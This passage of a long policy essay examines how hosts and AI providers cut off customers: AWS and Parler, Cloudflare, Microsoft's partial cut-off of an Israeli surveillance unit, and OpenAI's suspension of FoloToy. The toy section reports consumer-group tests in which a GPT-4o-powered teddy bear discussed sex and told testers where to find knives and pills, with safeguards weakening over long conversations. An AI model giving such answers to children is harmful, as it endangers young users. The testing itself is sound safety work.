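Parler was offline for five weeks, rather than the 12 hours Matze had expected. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*, he said that restoring the site was difficult because it had depended so heavily on Amazon's engineering, and that AWS's decision had deterred other suppliers. At least six large hosts reportedly refused Parler before a smaller company, SkySilk, took it on in mid-February, as PYMNTS reported. The press had obtained AWS's notice soon after Parler did, so every company Parler approached could read why AWS thought Parler dangerous.

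AWS told Congress in a letter that it had suspended only the services that made Parler's site public and had never closed the account. This mattered for Parler's data, which AWS preserved, but members could not log in either way.

The relaunched Parler said it would use software as well as people to look for violent posts. AWS could not hold it to that, because Parler was now another company's customer. Apple, which had removed Parler's app from its store the same weekend, kept more influence. It had asked for a plan to improve moderation, and it rejected the app again in February after finding slurs and Nazi symbols. It readmitted the app in May, with extra filters that blocked hateful posts for iPhone users. Apple could obtain this change because Parler still wanted to be in its store and Apple had said what Parler must do to return.

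Parler dropped its federal suit on 2 March and filed a new one in a state court in Seattle the same day, according to MyNorthwest's *Parler drops Amazon lawsuit, then files new one in King County court* (2021). The new complaint made 15 claims under state and local law, including breach of contract. Amazon moved the case to federal court, but Rothstein (2021), in *Order Granting Motion for Remand*, sent it back that September because the federal court lacked jurisdiction. Neither federal case ended with a ruling on whether AWS had broken its contract.

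### Cloudflare and the Daily Stormer

Most of Cloudflare's customers host their websites on other companies' servers. Cloudflare relays traffic between a site and its visitors, and filters out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a site with requests until it fails. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, used to argue that judging content at this point in the chain made no sense, because a site that lost Cloudflare would still exist and would only be slower and easier to attack.

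By August 2017 he thought this argument was becoming obsolete. In a post quoted in SlashGear's *Cloudflare Drops Daily Stormer After Being Provoked*, he wrote that attacks had grown so large that any site which upset people would go down unless a network like Cloudflare's protected it. If Cloudflare withdrew its protection, attackers would decide whether the site stayed online.

Prince wrote this while explaining why Cloudflare had just withdrawn its protection from the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. Gruber (2017) quotes him as saying that Cloudflare's terms let it end service at its "sole discretion", and that the tipping point was a claim by the site's operators that Cloudflare secretly shared their ideology. In an email to his staff, reprinted in New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017), he said more bluntly that he despised the people behind the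 site and had "had enough". Neither reason concerned a new danger to anyone, and the one about shared ideology concerned Cloudflare's own reputation.

Prince was uneasy about dropping the Daily Stormer. The first demands to do so had come from hackers who wanted Cloudflare out of the way so that they could attack the site, according to Fox Business' *Cloudflare Axes Daily Stormer, But Acknowledges Slippery Slope*, and Prince called this vigilante justice. In Cloudflare's *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, he asked for a consistent framework that respected due process. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised Cloudflare and the other companies that dropped the site for setting a dangerous precedent, as Morris (2017) reported in *Daily Stormer Takedown Is ‘Dangerous’ for Free Speech, Says Electronic Frontier Foundation*.

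Two years later, Cloudflare also ended service to 8chan, a forum for conspiracy theories. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince used the rule of law to explain when a company like his should judge content at all.

### The argument for neutrality

By 2022 Cloudflare had decided that both terminations were mistakes. On 31 August Prince and Starzak published *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, which bases the company's duty on the service it provides. Cloudflare accepts an obligation to remove content it stores if, for example, the content incites violence. If it only protects a site from attack, it will not withdraw that protection because it finds the content repugnant, though it will obey court orders and the law.

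They compared this protection to a telephone line, which the phone company does not disconnect when a customer says something racist, and to a fire brigade, which does not ask about the householder's character. The fire brigade is the stronger comparison. Cutting off a phone only stops the calls, but if Cloudflare removed a site's protection over what it published, it would be punishing speech by letting criminals attack the site.

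Prince and Starzak also doubted that Cloudflare had the "political legitimacy" to decide what stays online. More than 20% of the web used its security services, and its staff were not accountable to voters. Prince and Starzak thought legislatures and courts should make such decisions. They also thought a company that restricts access under a court order should link to the order so that people can see who required it.

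As evidence, Prince and Starzak wrote that both the 2017 and the 2019 terminations were followed by a "dramatic increase" in attempts by authoritarian governments to make Cloudflare drop human rights organisations, often by quoting Cloudflare's own explanations back to it. They gave no figures and named no countries, and Cloudflare has a commercial interest in not policing millions of customers. But the mechanism is easy to believe, because a company that says it has no power to judge content can refuse every such request on the same ground. Once it has dropped one site for being "reprehensible", it has to explain why it will not drop the next.

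Deferring to the law does not always protect vulnerable people. In April 2018, after Congress passed a law against online sex trafficking, Cloudflare stopped serving Switter, a social network for sex workers. Prince and Starzak write that Cloudflare still ends protection for content covered by that law.

### Three days later

Three days later, on 3 September 2022, Cloudflare made an exception to the policy and blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Prince called the decision "dangerous" and gave a much narrower reason than he had for the Daily Stormer. He wrote that over the previous 48 hours users had escalated specific threats against particular people until Cloudflare believed somebody's life was in immediate danger.

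Cloudflare had spent two weeks reporting possible crimes and imminent threats to law enforcement in several jurisdictions. Prince said the authorities were investigating them, but that the danger was growing faster than the legal process could move. He said companies had no way to work quickly with the authorities in an emergency, and he wanted one. He denied giving in to the activists who had pressed Cloudflare to drop the site, although he thought their campaign had made its users more aggressive.

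Prince did not describe the threats, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. His reasoning is still far better than in 2017, because it is based on the safety of identifiable people instead of the character of the site, and because he explained why Cloudflare could not leave the matter to the police. A government that wanted Cloudflare to drop a human rights group would find little in this reasoning to support its demand.

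Techdirt's *Everyone’s Mad At Cloudflare; Is There Room For Principled Takes On Moderation?* noted that Cloudflare's critics now complained it had waited too long. A provider that waits until threats are specific and imminent has little time left to warn the customer or try anything milder, and the people targeted have usually endured a good deal already.

Prince did not expect the block to solve the problem. The Daily Stormer and 8chan had come back through other suppliers, and he thought Kiwi Farms probably would too. He also warned that blocking the site could make the emergency worse, because its users might feel more isolated and lash out.

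AWS's decision about Parler meets part of this test. Users had named targets and a date in their posts, and the inauguration was ten days away. AWS was also Parler's host, and even Cloudflare accepts that a host has duties regarding the content on its servers. But AWS never mentioned to the court or Congress that it had asked law enforcement whether the threats were credible, while Peikoff said Parler had spent much of that week answering law enforcement requests.

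### Carrying words and generating them

Like a host, a model provider can stop a customer's product remotely and holds the customer responsible for its users. But an AI model generates its own replies, and the company that trained it can retrain it, block a reply or change which requests it fulfills. AWS did not write the threats on Parler and could not have made Parler's members write less threatening posts.

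This weakens the case for neutrality. A phone company can reasonably say that it is not responsible for its customers' conversations, but it would have trouble saying so if its own equipment generated half of what was said. The same control also means a model provider has less need to cut off a deployer. If a tutoring app's model starts encouraging self-harm, the provider can often block those replies without interrupting the algebra lessons. AWS had to ask Parler to remove posts, and when Parler was too slow, AWS's remaining option was to take down the site.

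The line between carrying and generating content isn't always clear. Suppose a social network uses a model to translate its members' posts and to chat with lonely members. If the model translates a member's threat from Portuguese into English, the threat is still the member's, and the provider is in much the same position as a host. If the model tells a lonely member that his neighbour deserves to be hurt, no other person wrote that message, so the network has no author to ban. The provider may have to treat the two features differently even though one company runs both through one account.

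Neutrality still matters when a deployer's customers use a model to express their own views. A provider that cuts off a campaign's speechwriting tool because it dislikes the campaign silences people much as a host would. It also gives governments the kind of precedent Cloudflare described. A ministry could cite that precedent to press a provider to cut off an opposition newspaper, whether a journalist or a model drafted the articles.

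Hosts and model providers also learn about harm in different ways. Parler's posts were public, so strangers could report them and AWS could check the reports. Conversations with an AI product are mostly private. Outsiders may hear about a harmful one only after somebody has been hurt, so a provider that waits for complaints, as AWS does, will often be late. The provider can instead monitor its own traffic, within the limits customers set on what it may read or keep. Hosts of private data face similar limits, as Microsoft found when it acted against an Israeli military customer.

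Cloudflare's hosting policy has a useful rule for model providers whose deployers serve many smaller customers. If one merchant on a shopping platform breaks the rules, Cloudflare does not automatically cut off the whole platform, because it thinks the company closest to the content can best judge and remove it. This works only while that company can find offenders about as fast as they arrive. AWS justified taking down all of Parler by arguing that Parler could not keep up. The best evidence for this was the 26,000 reported posts, although most of them had arrived in a single day and Parler had reviewed nearly all of them by the time the site went offline.

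## Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry: a partial cut-off without reading the customer's data

In 2025 Microsoft disabled part of its service to an Israeli military unit. The relevant files were private and stored on Microsoft's own servers, but its commitments to customers kept it from opening them, so it inferred from its own accounts and emails what the unit was probably doing. AWS did not face this restriction with Parler, where anyone could join and read the posts that AWS complained about.

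The provider was Microsoft, and the deployer was Israel's Ministry of Defense, in particular Unit 8200, a signals intelligence unit comparable to the US National Security Agency. The service was Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which rents out storage and AI tools, including OpenAI's models. The people with the most at stake were Palestinians whose phone calls the unit recorded. They were not end users, and they could not have complained to Microsoft because they had no way of knowing whose servers held their calls.

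### A clean result in May

In January 2025 the Guardian, working with an Israeli-Palestinian magazine and a Hebrew-language news site, reported that dozens of Israeli army units had bought Microsoft's cloud services and that sales had risen sharply during the war in Gaza. In February an Associated Press (AP) investigation, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), reported that by March 2024 the Israeli military was using Microsoft's and OpenAI's AI nearly 200 times as much as before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to compile, transcribe and translate calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance, and could then cross-check them with its own targeting systems. OpenAI, whose models the military bought through Azure, said it had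 no partnership with the military.

Another officer had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. This is a problem with the tested envelope, because a translation tool that is good enough for business letters can be far too unreliable for choosing targets. Microsoft's published findings address whether the ministry kept to its contract, but not this problem.

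Microsoft (2025) responded to its critics on 15 May, saying that an internal review and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. These limits don't explain what the review missed, because the recordings were reportedly in Microsoft's own data centres.

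### The August report

On 6 August the Guardian and the same two partners published another joint investigation. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. It reports that Unit 8200 moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls into a segregated area of Azure, which Microsoft engineers had helped design after the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021.

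According to the leaked documents, servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, though the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity. The Israeli military said that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold the ministry cloud and AI services.

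On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. It also said that its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians, so the lawyers only had to find out what the unit was doing.

### Evidence from bills and emails

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees the result on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the reviewers had used financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had never opened the ministry's content. They had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

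A cloud company's records can show how much each account stores, where, and which tools it runs, because the company charges for them. Its employees' emails may also show what the customer asked for. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that nobody had to explain the project to managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, who knew that the unit had run out of space on its servers and that the files were audio.

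But a bill can't show what is in a file. The reporters equated 11,500 terabytes with about 200 million hours of audio, which is right only if all the data is audio, and an army also stores drone video. A bill also can't show whose calls the unit kept, which matters because Microsoft's rule is against mass surveillance and a suspect's call takes up as much space as anyone else's. The amount of storage is still some evidence. Before Azure, the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects on its own servers, so its need for vastly more space suggests that it was recording many people it did not suspect.

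The records are even weaker evidence of what officers did with the calls. Smith's notice doesn't mention airstrikes, name Unit 8200, or state outright that the ministry had broken its contract. Microsoft was apparently blunter in private. Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* cites the Guardian's report that Microsoft had told Israeli officials the unit had violated its terms.

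According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company also invited the ministry to supply information showing that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Microsoft doesn't say how the ministry answered. Such an invitation is sensible when a provider won't open a customer's files, since the customer can open them itself. It is less useful with an intelligence agency, which may refuse to explain itself to a foreign company whether or not it has broken the rules.

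### Why the first review found nothing

The May review had also relied on interviews and documents. One reason the second review did better is that the Guardian had given it a specific unit, country and quantity of data to look for. In May, Microsoft was trying to answer the much vaguer question of whether its technology had harmed people in Gaza, which is hard to determine from storage bills.

Some employees may also have withheld what they knew. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". Some of the engineers on the project were veterans of Unit 8200. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* cites people familiar with the later inquiry, who said it had examined conflicting loyalties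 among employees in Tel Aviv, some of whom still served in the unit as reservists. An inquiry that doesn't read the customer's files depends on the provider's own staff to keep records and answer truthfully, so it is least reliable when those staff sympathise with the customer.

Smith thanked the Guardian, saying that some of its sources outside Microsoft had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The reporters also had sources at Microsoft and copies of its internal documents, so at least some of the whistle-blowing went to the press. IHRB therefore seems to separate journalism from whistle-blowing too sharply when it concludes that journalism and the legal review that followed prompted Microsoft to act, and that internal criticism and whistle-blowing did not. A staff group, No Azure for Apartheid, had been campaigning against the contracts since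 2024, and Microsoft had dismissed some of the protesters.

### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that Unit 8200 lost access to large-scale data processing and AI-powered analysis. The ministry kept its software, technical support, other Azure services and AI tools, including translation. Microsoft also continued its work on Israel's cyber defence. It therefore restricted the ministry's service overall but cut off the surveillance project, at least on Azure.

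Microsoft had good reason to stop there. Its evidence concerned one group of subscriptions, and ending the whole contract would have withdrawn cyber defence from a country at war because of an unrelated project.

The difficulty was keeping the project from moving to another account. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an AP report, Microsoft declined to say how it would stop the military from shifting the work to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft could probably catch a crude attempt, because thousands of terabytes under another of the ministry's accounts would appear in the same billing records that the reviewers had just used. But a careful customer could keep the recordings elsewhere and send only selected calls to Azure for translation, which the ministry was still allowed to buy, and the bill would show what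 looked like ordinary translation work.

Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Microsoft's headquarters had gone on to examine other military units, sent a team to Israel, and found further uses that it considered breaches. If so, the September decision dealt only with the part of the problem that reporters had already found.

### Where the recordings went

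Seven weeks passed between the Guardian's report and the cut-off. Soon after the report, somebody moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Dutch data centre, possibly to AWS, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to requests for comment. Military officials told Israeli reporters that the unit had backed up its data before losing access.

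A long public review is fairer to the customer than the single day AWS gave Parler, but it also gives the customer time to move the disputed material elsewhere. Microsoft could have suspended the subscriptions on 15 August while Covington carried out the review. But it would have been acting on press reports alone, against an army at war, and might only have delayed the move.

Moving off Azure was not easy, since the unit had used it for real-time processing and pattern recognition as well as storage. But Globes reported that, by some estimates, defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google by May 2026. Those companies share Nimbus, a $1.2 billion government cloud contract signed in 2021, and observers believe its terms make it hard for either to cancel unilaterally. If the recordings were part of that move, they went to a supplier less able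 to object than Microsoft had been. Microsoft ended its part in the project, but there is no public evidence that Unit 8200 now records fewer calls.

An anonymous Israeli security official told the AP that the decision had caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The official had a motive to say so, because signs of damage may encourage other suppliers to cut off the military too.

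A document in an American criminal case suggests that Israel did lose access to some data. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 on the prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the 7 October attack. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had given the FBI six recordings of calls on his phone lines. It later told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to open the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked the services that stored them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to stop the FBI and Shin Bet from authenticating the copies, and no ruling has been reported.

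If that account is right, the backups were incomplete, and the cut-off blocked access to evidence that a prosecutor needs and a defendant is entitled to test. A provider can reduce this risk by shutting down the analysis tools at once but giving the customer a limited period to retrieve stored files under supervision. But the customer could also use that period to retrieve the recordings that the provider objects to.

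### Too little, or too much power

Hossam Nasr, an organiser with No Azure for Apartheid whom Microsoft had fired, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but said it affected only a small subset of services to one unit. Human Rights Watch (2025) called the decision an important first step and asked Microsoft to review all its business with Israeli authorities.

Many Israeli commentators worried about the opposite problem. *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an op-ed for the Israel Democracy Institute, warned that a compliance officer abroad could next disable battlefield maps or the app that warns civilians of air raids. It argued that keeping the servers in Israel would not help as long as a foreign company controlled their software. It called for Israel to build its own capacity or at least to demand "ironclad contractual guarantees". Unless narrowly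 drafted, such a guarantee would protect the surveillance project as well as the air-raid app.

Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, argues that courts tend to defer to security agencies, especially in wartime, and that an agency that has just failed to prevent an attack has strong incentives to watch everyone. A supplier may then be the only outsider able to refuse to help. But Berger urges extraordinary caution before a company cuts an agency off from data it has stored, because agencies that fear this will stop relying on private suppliers. Within months, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over the company's restrictions.

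Berger also asks where such a refusal should end, and whether Microsoft should worry about the unit's use of Word and Excel if it objects to the surveillance itself and not just to hosting it. Microsoft has never explained where it draws this line. Its choice of services suggests a workable answer, which is to withdraw what the project depends on and cannot easily replace. A word processor would never meet that test, but Azure's storage came close in 2022, when the unit had run out of space.

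### What changed in 2026

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli subsidiary, was "stepping down", and praised the subsidiary's growth under him (The National, 2026). Globes reported that he left after the inquiry into the ministry's use of Azure, amid claims that local managers had not been open with headquarters. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft put the Israeli business under its French one.

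Microsoft published its final summary of the affair by early June. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft announced no new prohibition, since its terms already covered mass surveillance, but it promised several changes to how it checks customers and staff:

- a stronger human-rights review before it signs national-security contracts;
- closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments;
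- periodic reviews of its policies and how they apply when a project grows or a war begins;
- more guidance for employees on acceptable use and on when to raise a concern;
- more ways for employees to report concerns, including an anonymous channel that it had opened the previous autumn.

The review before signing is probably the most useful of these. Unit 8200 had told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including top-secret material, and the two sides' engineers were in daily contact in 2022. Microsoft could have asked then what the data was, and declined the work if the answer was unsatisfactory, without opening any files. The clearance review addresses a related weakness, which is that employees sworn to secrecy by a customer may not feel free to tell headquarters what the customer is doing.

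None of these measures lets Microsoft verify what a customer does once the contract is running. Outsiders have only Microsoft's summary to judge by, and it omits the departures in Israel. In December 2025, shareholders had rejected a proposal to make the company assess how well its human-rights checks work.

In August 2026, KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that the protesters still wanted Microsoft to end its work with the Israeli military. The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of the year, and both sides reportedly wanted a smaller one. A renewal would let Microsoft ask for terms it could not easily impose partway through the old contract, such as a written description of any very large store of data, or inspection by a cleared third party that both sides trust.

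## OpenAI and small developers: the teddy bear and earlier suspensions

On 13 November 2025 an American consumer group published conversations in which Kumma, a teddy bear, discussed sex and explained where to find knives. By the next day OpenAI had suspended FoloToy, the Singapore company that made the bear. In comparison, Microsoft took seven weeks and hired a law firm before it cut off a surveillance project.

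OpenAI was the provider and FoloToy was the deployer. The end users were children, who had not agreed to any terms and may not have known that the bear was sending their words to a language model.

### An hour with a teddy bear

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), its yearly survey of dangerous toys, the US PIRG Education Fund bought four toys with chatbots inside. One could not hold an internet connection, so the group tested the other three: Kumma, a $99 teddy bear; Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to xAI's model; and Miko 3, a small robot on wheels. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner picked another model on FoloToy's website.

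The researchers asked each toy about dangerous household objects. They also asked about sex, drugs and violence, both early in a conversation and after ten minutes to an hour of talking. The toys did not always answer the same question the same way, so the published exchanges are samples and can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Kumma, running on GPT-4o, told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. It sometimes advised asking an adult but still answered, suggesting a kitchen drawer or knife block for the knives. Curio's rocket refused most of these questions but suggested a drawer for plastic bags. Miko 3, set for a five-year-old, gave likely places for bags and matches.

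Kumma also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, but it was then running Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. Press reports mixed up the two models. Landymore's *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught* also attributed the locations of the knives and pills to Mistral's model, while OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) mentioned the match-lighting advice when reporting OpenAI's suspension. The difference matters because OpenAI could withdraw only its own models, and Mistral's was another option on the same menu.

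The sexual content came from GPT-4o. Early in a conversation Kumma tended to give a little information and then change the subject, but it gradually stopped doing so. In one exchange a researcher talked about the cartoon Peppa Pig and ideas for a date, and then mentioned "kink". Kumma explained the term, listed several varieties and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In conversations of up to an hour it described sex positions and bondage, and brought up role-play scenarios that the researcher had not mentioned.

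PIRG accepted that a child was unlikely to use that word or ask such persistent questions. But once one adult topic came up, Kumma began adding others, and a child can pick up a word from an older sibling without knowing what it means.

OpenAI had already said publicly, in August 2025, that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew. A companion toy is supposed to keep a child talking, so Kumma relied on them in the conditions where they were less dependable. In the terms used for other deployers, the bear was outside the tested envelope, whether or not it broke a rule.

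The deployer's design made a large difference. Miko 3 retained little of a conversation after a few prompts, so the conversation had little chance to drift. Curio's rocket stayed within its limits in both short and long conversations. Curio's privacy notice lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. This suggests that a toymaker could get much better behaviour from the same provider's models, although Curio does not say which model the rocket uses.

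### Which rule the bear broke

Before publishing, PIRG asked OpenAI about companies that put OpenAI's models into children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which required deployers to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to sexual, violent or other age-inappropriate content. It said it offered deployers tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its services for violations. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toymakers had to use these tools or whether they did use them.

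OpenAI also told PIRG that nobody under 13 was allowed to use any of its models. Taken literally, that would rule out a toy for a four-year-old, however well it behaved. Yet OpenAI was supplying toymakers. It had also announced a partnership with Mattel, though their first products together were not to be aimed at children under 13, as OPB reported.

When OpenAI suspended FoloToy, it relied on another rule, the ban on using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". This was more practical for OpenAI than enforcing the minimum age, which would have meant cutting off every deployer with a toy for small children. Under the ban, it could act against only the deployer whose toy an outsider had just caught misbehaving. But this also meant that a toymaker could learn whether its product was acceptable only after the product had misbehaved.

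### Ten days off sale

FoloToy responded to the report by halting sales of only Kumma. Its marketing director, Hugo Wu, promised an internal audit of the model's safety, the content filters, data protection and the safeguards for children, according to OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*.

On Friday 14 November, PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy (date from CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM*, 2025). FoloToy had by then stopped selling all its products, Landymore reported in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, an Ars Technica article reposted by Aggregoctt. OpenAI also did not say whether it had warned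 FoloToy first.

FoloToy announced on 24 November that it had begun restoring sales after "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement". It said it had improved its content moderation and sent new safety rules through its cloud system, which would let bears already sold receive them. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, told Landymore that a week seemed short but that the real test was whether the toys now behaved better.

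PIRG tested Kumma again in December and found that it no longer explained kinks or how to light a match. In PIRG's tests a year later, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. OpenAI doesn't deserve all the credit for the improvement, because FoloToy was also facing bad publicity worldwide and had changed its filters, and perhaps its model, in the same ten days.

OpenAI had good reason to suspend FoloToy's whole account on the first day rather than do something milder, such as forcing stricter filters on it. The teddy bear's users were very young, and its maker had evidently not checked how it behaved in a long conversation. Children also lost little, since a toy bear has no vital function. OpenAI handled the next step less well, because it never said publicly what FoloToy would have to fix to regain access. Apple did tell Parler what to fix, and Parler added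 extra filters in response.

### Which model came back

Reporters gave different accounts of which model the relaunched bear used. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* found the phrase "powered by GPT-4o" on FoloToy's website and inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of the newer GPT-5.1 in the owners' model menu, but could not tell which model was the default. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy would confirm to him that access was back. The news agency AFP, in eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, cited FoloToy's website in reporting that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

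The claim that OpenAI restored access is probably wrong. When PIRG asked OpenAI about it for a report published in March 2026, OpenAI replied that FoloToy's access was still revoked. FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 at the time. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* lists three possible explanations, which are that FoloToy's advertising was false, that the company had opened another account under a different name, or that it was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. In the third case the advertising would still be wrong, because GPT-5.1 is not an open-weight model.

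Another possibility is that FoloToy bought access to an OpenAI model through an intermediary. Coze is a platform for building chatbots, and such platforms can pass requests to other companies' models. In that case, OpenAI could truthfully say it had revoked FoloToy's account while its model kept answering children. There is no direct evidence that this happened. All that can be said with confidence is that OpenAI reported no reinstatement and announced no conditions for one, and that FoloToy put a talking bear back on sale within days.

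OpenAI had similar trouble with Alilo, whose talking bunny supposedly ran on an OpenAI model. OpenAI said it had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain, Aggregoctt reported. Either Alilo was exaggerating or its traffic was arriving under another name. A provider can't suspend a deployer's account if it can't tell which account the product uses.

### Why an outsider found it first

Everything objectionable that Kumma said while running on GPT-4o came from OpenAI's own servers, and OpenAI was monitoring its traffic. Even so, PIRG found the fault by talking for an hour to a bear that anyone could buy.

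Part of the explanation is that most of these replies are harmless in another setting. An adult who asks where people keep knives has probably just moved house, and adults may discuss sex with a chatbot. A classifier that judges each message by itself will miss the problem unless its input indicates that the listener is a child. OpenAI could have learned this from FoloToy's standing instructions, if FoloToy used them to tell the model to play a teddy bear, or by asking FoloToy when it signed up.

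There may also have been nothing to detect. If no child had led Kumma into a long conversation about sex before the researchers did, monitoring would not have found one. Monitoring can find harm that is already happening, but someone has to test a toy to learn how it would respond if a child asked.

FoloToy was best placed to do that. In Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*, Cross said toy companies could easily have spotted many of the faults PIRG found. Unlike some competitors, FoloToy did not even claim on its website to have strong guardrails.

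OpenAI no longer reviewed developers' products before launch, so nobody there had to look at the bear either. In early 2026, PIRG tested what checks remained by applying for developer accounts. It used the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Landymore reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI asked no substantive questions and required little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the product was for and whether it was meant for minors.

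PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time. NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewrite of an NBC News report, identifies the platforms as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Anthropic allows products for minors if the deployer adds suitable safeguards, so opening the account was not in itself a mistake. But NBC found that Anthropic's extra rules on minors never appeared to developers who signed up as individuals instead of organisations, so a toymaker who chose the wrong account type might never have seen them.

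### Reviewing children's products before supply

OpenAI already requires some intermediaries and national-security customers to get approval before they start. There is a good case for requiring the same of companies that make children's products. Children cannot judge the answers they get, OpenAI's minimum age suggests that it does not consider its chatbot suitable for them, and a parent who buys a teddy bear is unlikely to have checked which model it uses.

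The number of products also looks small enough to check. PIRG found just over 20 toys on sale that claimed to use OpenAI's models and five that claimed to use Google's. Even if the true number were ten times higher, a provider with billions in revenue could buy each toy and spend an afternoon talking to it.

Google's written policy is stricter. It forbids deployers to use its models in services aimed at people under 18 or likely to attract them, so the five toys were in breach if their claims were true. But the advertising is poor evidence. NBC News Clone noted that advertising for some of the toys in PIRG's survey misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed that the toys ran on both companies' models. A ban means Google doesn't have to decide which toys are safe, but someone still has to look for the toys. Cross told Landymore that if she ran an AI company, she would at least want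 a list of everyone who said they were making a product for children.

The main objection is that approval goes out of date. FoloToy could change its instructions or filters the day after a review, and a Kumma owner could switch to a different model without telling anyone. Deployers can also avoid the review by misdescribing their product. Kumma carried no age range, and Amazon sellers promoted AI toys for children as young as three while listing them for ages 16 to 18, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Parents might also treat a provider's approval as a guarantee, which would help the toymaker sell the toy and leave the provider partly to blame if something went wrong.

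These are reasons to keep a review modest and to repeat it. A provider could ask every new deployer whether children will use the product and, if so, test it in conversations of at least an hour, then test it again when the product or the model changes. This review would miss deployers who lie, but nothing suggests that FoloToy lied to OpenAI to get access. The review would catch an honest toymaker whose bear hadn't been tested.

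### What toy tests found in 2026

The rest of the market did not improve as Kumma did. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026) covered three toys, including Miko 3, and rated 27% of their outputs inappropriate for children.

PIRG tested seven toys for its report that November. Alilo's bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a rigorous review after the first. A panda from GoLabs gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Daily Voice reported that the filters in both toys became less reliable as the conversation went on. OpenAI had described this weakness 15 months earlier.

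FoloToy lost a supplier and fixed its bear, while Alilo faced only criticism and did not fix its bunny. Two companies are far too few to show that suspension works where bad press fails, because they also differed in other ways.

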